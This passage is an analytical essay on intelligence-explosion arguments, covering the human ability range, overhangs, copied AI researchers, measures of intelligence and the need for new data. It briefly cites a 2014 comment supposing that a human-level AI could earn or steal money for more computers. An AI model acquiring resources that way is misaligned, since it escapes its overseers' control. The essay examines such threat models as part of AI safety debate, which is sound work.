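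Critics who argue against Yudkowsky that the range of human ability is wide also give him some support on the returns to better brains. Human brains are built much alike, and evolution produced them from something like a chimpanzee's in a short time. Slate Star Codex thought that if such small changes in design make such large differences in ability, intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Grace's partial answer was that harmful mutations could cause much of the variation between people, and that breaking a random part makes a machine worse but doesn't show that the machine is easy to improve.

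The well-known critics did not contest any of this. Thorstad's list of Bostrom's reasons omits the narrow range, and Kelly attacked the idea of a single scale without asking how much of it people occupy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis came closer to contesting it. In a passage that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he objects that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. His objection challenges Bostrom's inference from intelligence to power, but not how fast machines would cross the human range. Most sceptics doubted that machines would reach the bottom of that range any time soon, so its width probably seemed unimportant to them.

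Language models have since crossed parts of the range of human ability faster than chess programs did, but more slowly than Bostrom warned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and that two years later they outscored experts with PhDs. In 2025, Yudkowsky agreed on Twitter that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He later explained that he had been wrong about how long the crossing would take, not about how much room there is above Einstein.

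This is a fair test because the warning depended only on steady progress, not on machines improving themselves. A crossing that takes years gives people some notice, though much less than we would expect from Grace's chess data.

### What was left for a human-level AI to find?

Bostrom argues for low recalcitrance near human level, meaning that a machine at that level would be easy to make more intelligent. His argument depends on an overhang of resources that the machine has not yet used when it arrives, such as the books in the Library of Congress.

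Developers trained language models on a large part of the web, and the models learned to read in the process. By early 2023 the best of them had more general knowledge than any living person, though they were still guessing at hard science questions. Bostrom expected such text to produce a jump after machines reached human level, but it had already helped the models get there over several generations.

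In 2014, a commenter in *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read the internet. The commenter described this almost exactly, including the gradual progress of "an incrementally better stupid intelligence".

Two replies in that discussion tried to defend the overhang argument. The first was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers, though its author conceded that this would matter only to a very small project, not one with a government's budget. The second was that the timing doesn't matter, because a machine already has speed and memory that no person has and so becomes superintelligent as soon as the quality of its thinking reaches human level.

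The second reply has held up better. Today's models know about far more subjects than people do but are worse at some other things, such as choosing research goals. If one missing skill holds a system back, adding it could make the whole system much more capable at once. But this is Bostrom's argument about a missing insight, which needs separate evidence, and the unread library isn't evidence for it.

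Money now limits the hardware overhang too. Another participant in the 2014 discussion imagined a system that runs on $100 million of computers, which a government could scale up a thousandfold for $100 billion. A company that already spends $100 billion would need $100 trillion to do the same, close to the world's annual economic output.

One kind of spare hardware remains, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing one, so the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens over the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each AI worker needs 50 tokens a second, the company could run about 100,000 workers without buying more chips. The real number would be lower, since chips are less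 efficient at generating text than at training on it.

Developers also keep finding unused ability in models they have already trained, by giving them better prompts, tools and more time to reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements are equivalent to tripling efficiency each year. This unused ability is an overhang in Bostrom's sense, but companies have been using it up gradually, and they began well before their systems could do most AI research.

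Critics mostly did not challenge this claim, though it would have been easy to dispute. Thorstad discussed the library but not when the machine would read it.

### Are a thousand copies worth a thousand researchers?

Nobody seems to dispute that a company can copy a program or run it faster. Hanson, the most persistent critic of a local explosion, bases his own forecasts on copied minds. People disagree about how much the copies would add.

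Chapter II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence", claims that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less. This depends on copying, because without it the first AI to match a good researcher would add only one good researcher.

Many critics, including Chollet and Walsh, were picturing a single mind, so they didn't address the claim that an AI could be copied. Chiang did consider the number of minds, but not the possibility of copying the best AI.

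The two sides argued most directly in the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*. The sceptical reader who had warned about shared blind spots predicted that a software company staffed by copies of one engineer would become a "groupthink factory", and also cited OpenAI results in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in accuracy. The paper's co-author answered that those results describe more effort spent on a single task, whereas copies could work on many tasks in parallel.

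Each side is right about a different kind of work. On a project with a thousand separate bugs to fix, a thousand copies of a good programmer are probably worth at least as much as a thousand programmers. Copies that think alike are less useful for finding a new idea. If each of a hundred researchers has an independent 1% chance of thinking of the right approach, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will, but if they are copies that all think alike, the chance stays at 1%. The chance for real copies would be somewhere in between, because developers can give them different training and instructions.

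Some work also has to happen in order, with each step depending on the last, so running the copies faster can shorten it but adding more of them can't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a company could use additional computing to give each AI researcher more time to reason instead of running more researchers.

The bold claim is that AIs could do a decade's research in a year. Suppose that 10,000 people now do this research and 100 million AIs join them. The workforce would be roughly 10,000 times as large, and research would have to go ten times as fast. That would happen if every tenfold increase in the workforce sped up progress by 78%. The forecast could still come true if the AIs duplicated much of one another's work, provided they had enough computing power for their experiments.

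*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows a similar calculation for research in general. It estimates that the computing available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Even if the value of the AI workers rises only with the square root of their number, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year.

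The sceptical reader's objection does little to rule out a burst of rapid progress. It is a stronger objection to the claim that software research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, because assuming that each extra copy contributes modestly less can turn the acceleration into a slowdown.

Recent figures don't measure the discount. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI completes counts only finished work. Comparing copies with researchers also requires knowing how many copies did that work and how much more twice as many would have finished.

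### What would it mean to double intelligence?

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* argued that nobody can model an intelligence explosion without a way to measure intelligence. If one computer calculates square roots twice as fast as another, is it twice as smart, or is it smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead?

Safety writers mostly accepted the complaint that intelligence may not be a single quantity, and worked around it, most recently by modelling the efficiency of software instead. Chalmers's proportionality thesis depends on intelligence being a single quantity, as does any forecast in which intelligence doubles every so many months. An AI could still improve several abilities at once without such a quantity, but Bostrom's equation would then have to become a set of equations that account for how much each ability helps the others.

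Critics also had a reason not to press too hard on the lack of a unit of intelligence, because Thorstad's argument that recalcitrance rises depends on such a unit as much as Bostrom's argument that it falls.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. People disagree about what intelligence is, and even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide what numbers to attach to the ranking. The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings.

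The length of tasks that an AI can complete is now a popular unit. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Ord compares this to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs between failures. If an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its horizon is related to its reliability like this:

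| Success rate on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |

The last improvement increases the time horizon tenfold but reliability by less than one percentage point. At 100% reliability the horizon is infinite, yet nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord points out that such an AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, because it is perfect only at the kinds of task in the test.

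Research output looks like a more promising measure, since it feeds back into AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. This works well while the AI does the same things as people, but less well if it has ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have had. The paper doesn't try to estimate how fast research effort would grow beyond human level.

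An index that combines many benchmarks gives a broader ranking, but somebody has to choose how much weight each skill gets and still has to choose a scale.

A speed-up can be described without a unit of progress. If AI help lets researchers reach in one year a level that people alone would have reached in ten, progress is ten times as fast, whatever numbers anyone attaches to the levels. The forecast in Situational Awareness has this form, and so does METR's estimate that Anthropic was making two years' progress in one. But this method requires estimating how fast people would have progressed alone, which gets harder the longer AI has been helping them.

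The lack of a unit for measuring intelligence is a serious problem for a curve that plots intelligence against time, but a much smaller problem for the claim that progress will become dangerously fast.

### Can thinking replace new data?

Benthall argued that a system that can't get new data soon stops improving as a predictor, and Kelly made a similar point about experiments. If they are right, an AI couldn't go from human level to mastery of every science just by thinking. An explosion within hours would be very unlikely, and so would the success of any plan that depends on getting an unfamiliar technology to work on the first attempt.

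Both sides agreed that a mind needs some evidence about the world and differed only over how much. Among safety writers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both describe an AI that draws on the outside world. Neither side said which kinds of improvement need new measurements and which don't, perhaps because they already agreed that some evidence was needed.

Language models made the question more pressing, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a very large model trained this way becomes superhuman at imitating people, including people of average intelligence, which is different from becoming more intelligent than people. It predicts that progress beyond human level will be slow, with each further gain requiring much more computing power.

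Developers have found a way around part of the problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem and a computer checks the result, for example by running a program's tests. The model's attempts become training data, and the checker supplies information that wasn't in the human text. This extends what AlphaGo Zero did in Go to mathematics and programming.

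Existing data may also contain more information than people have extracted from it. AlphaFold could not have worked without the laboratory results that biologists had collected over decades, but it predicted protein structures better than biologists had been able to.

Neither example helps much where a computer can't check the answer. Ord thinks performance may level off in such fields, and he lists training data among the possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Much of what people know is never written down, including how to handle delicate equipment and what everyone in a particular office takes for granted. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics.

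New data is easier to get in AI research than in most fields, because the experiments happen inside computers. The need for it is therefore less of an obstacle to rapid progress in AI research than to what the resulting systems could do in other fields. Those systems might be superb at designing software and still have to wait years, as people do, to find out whether a drug is safe.
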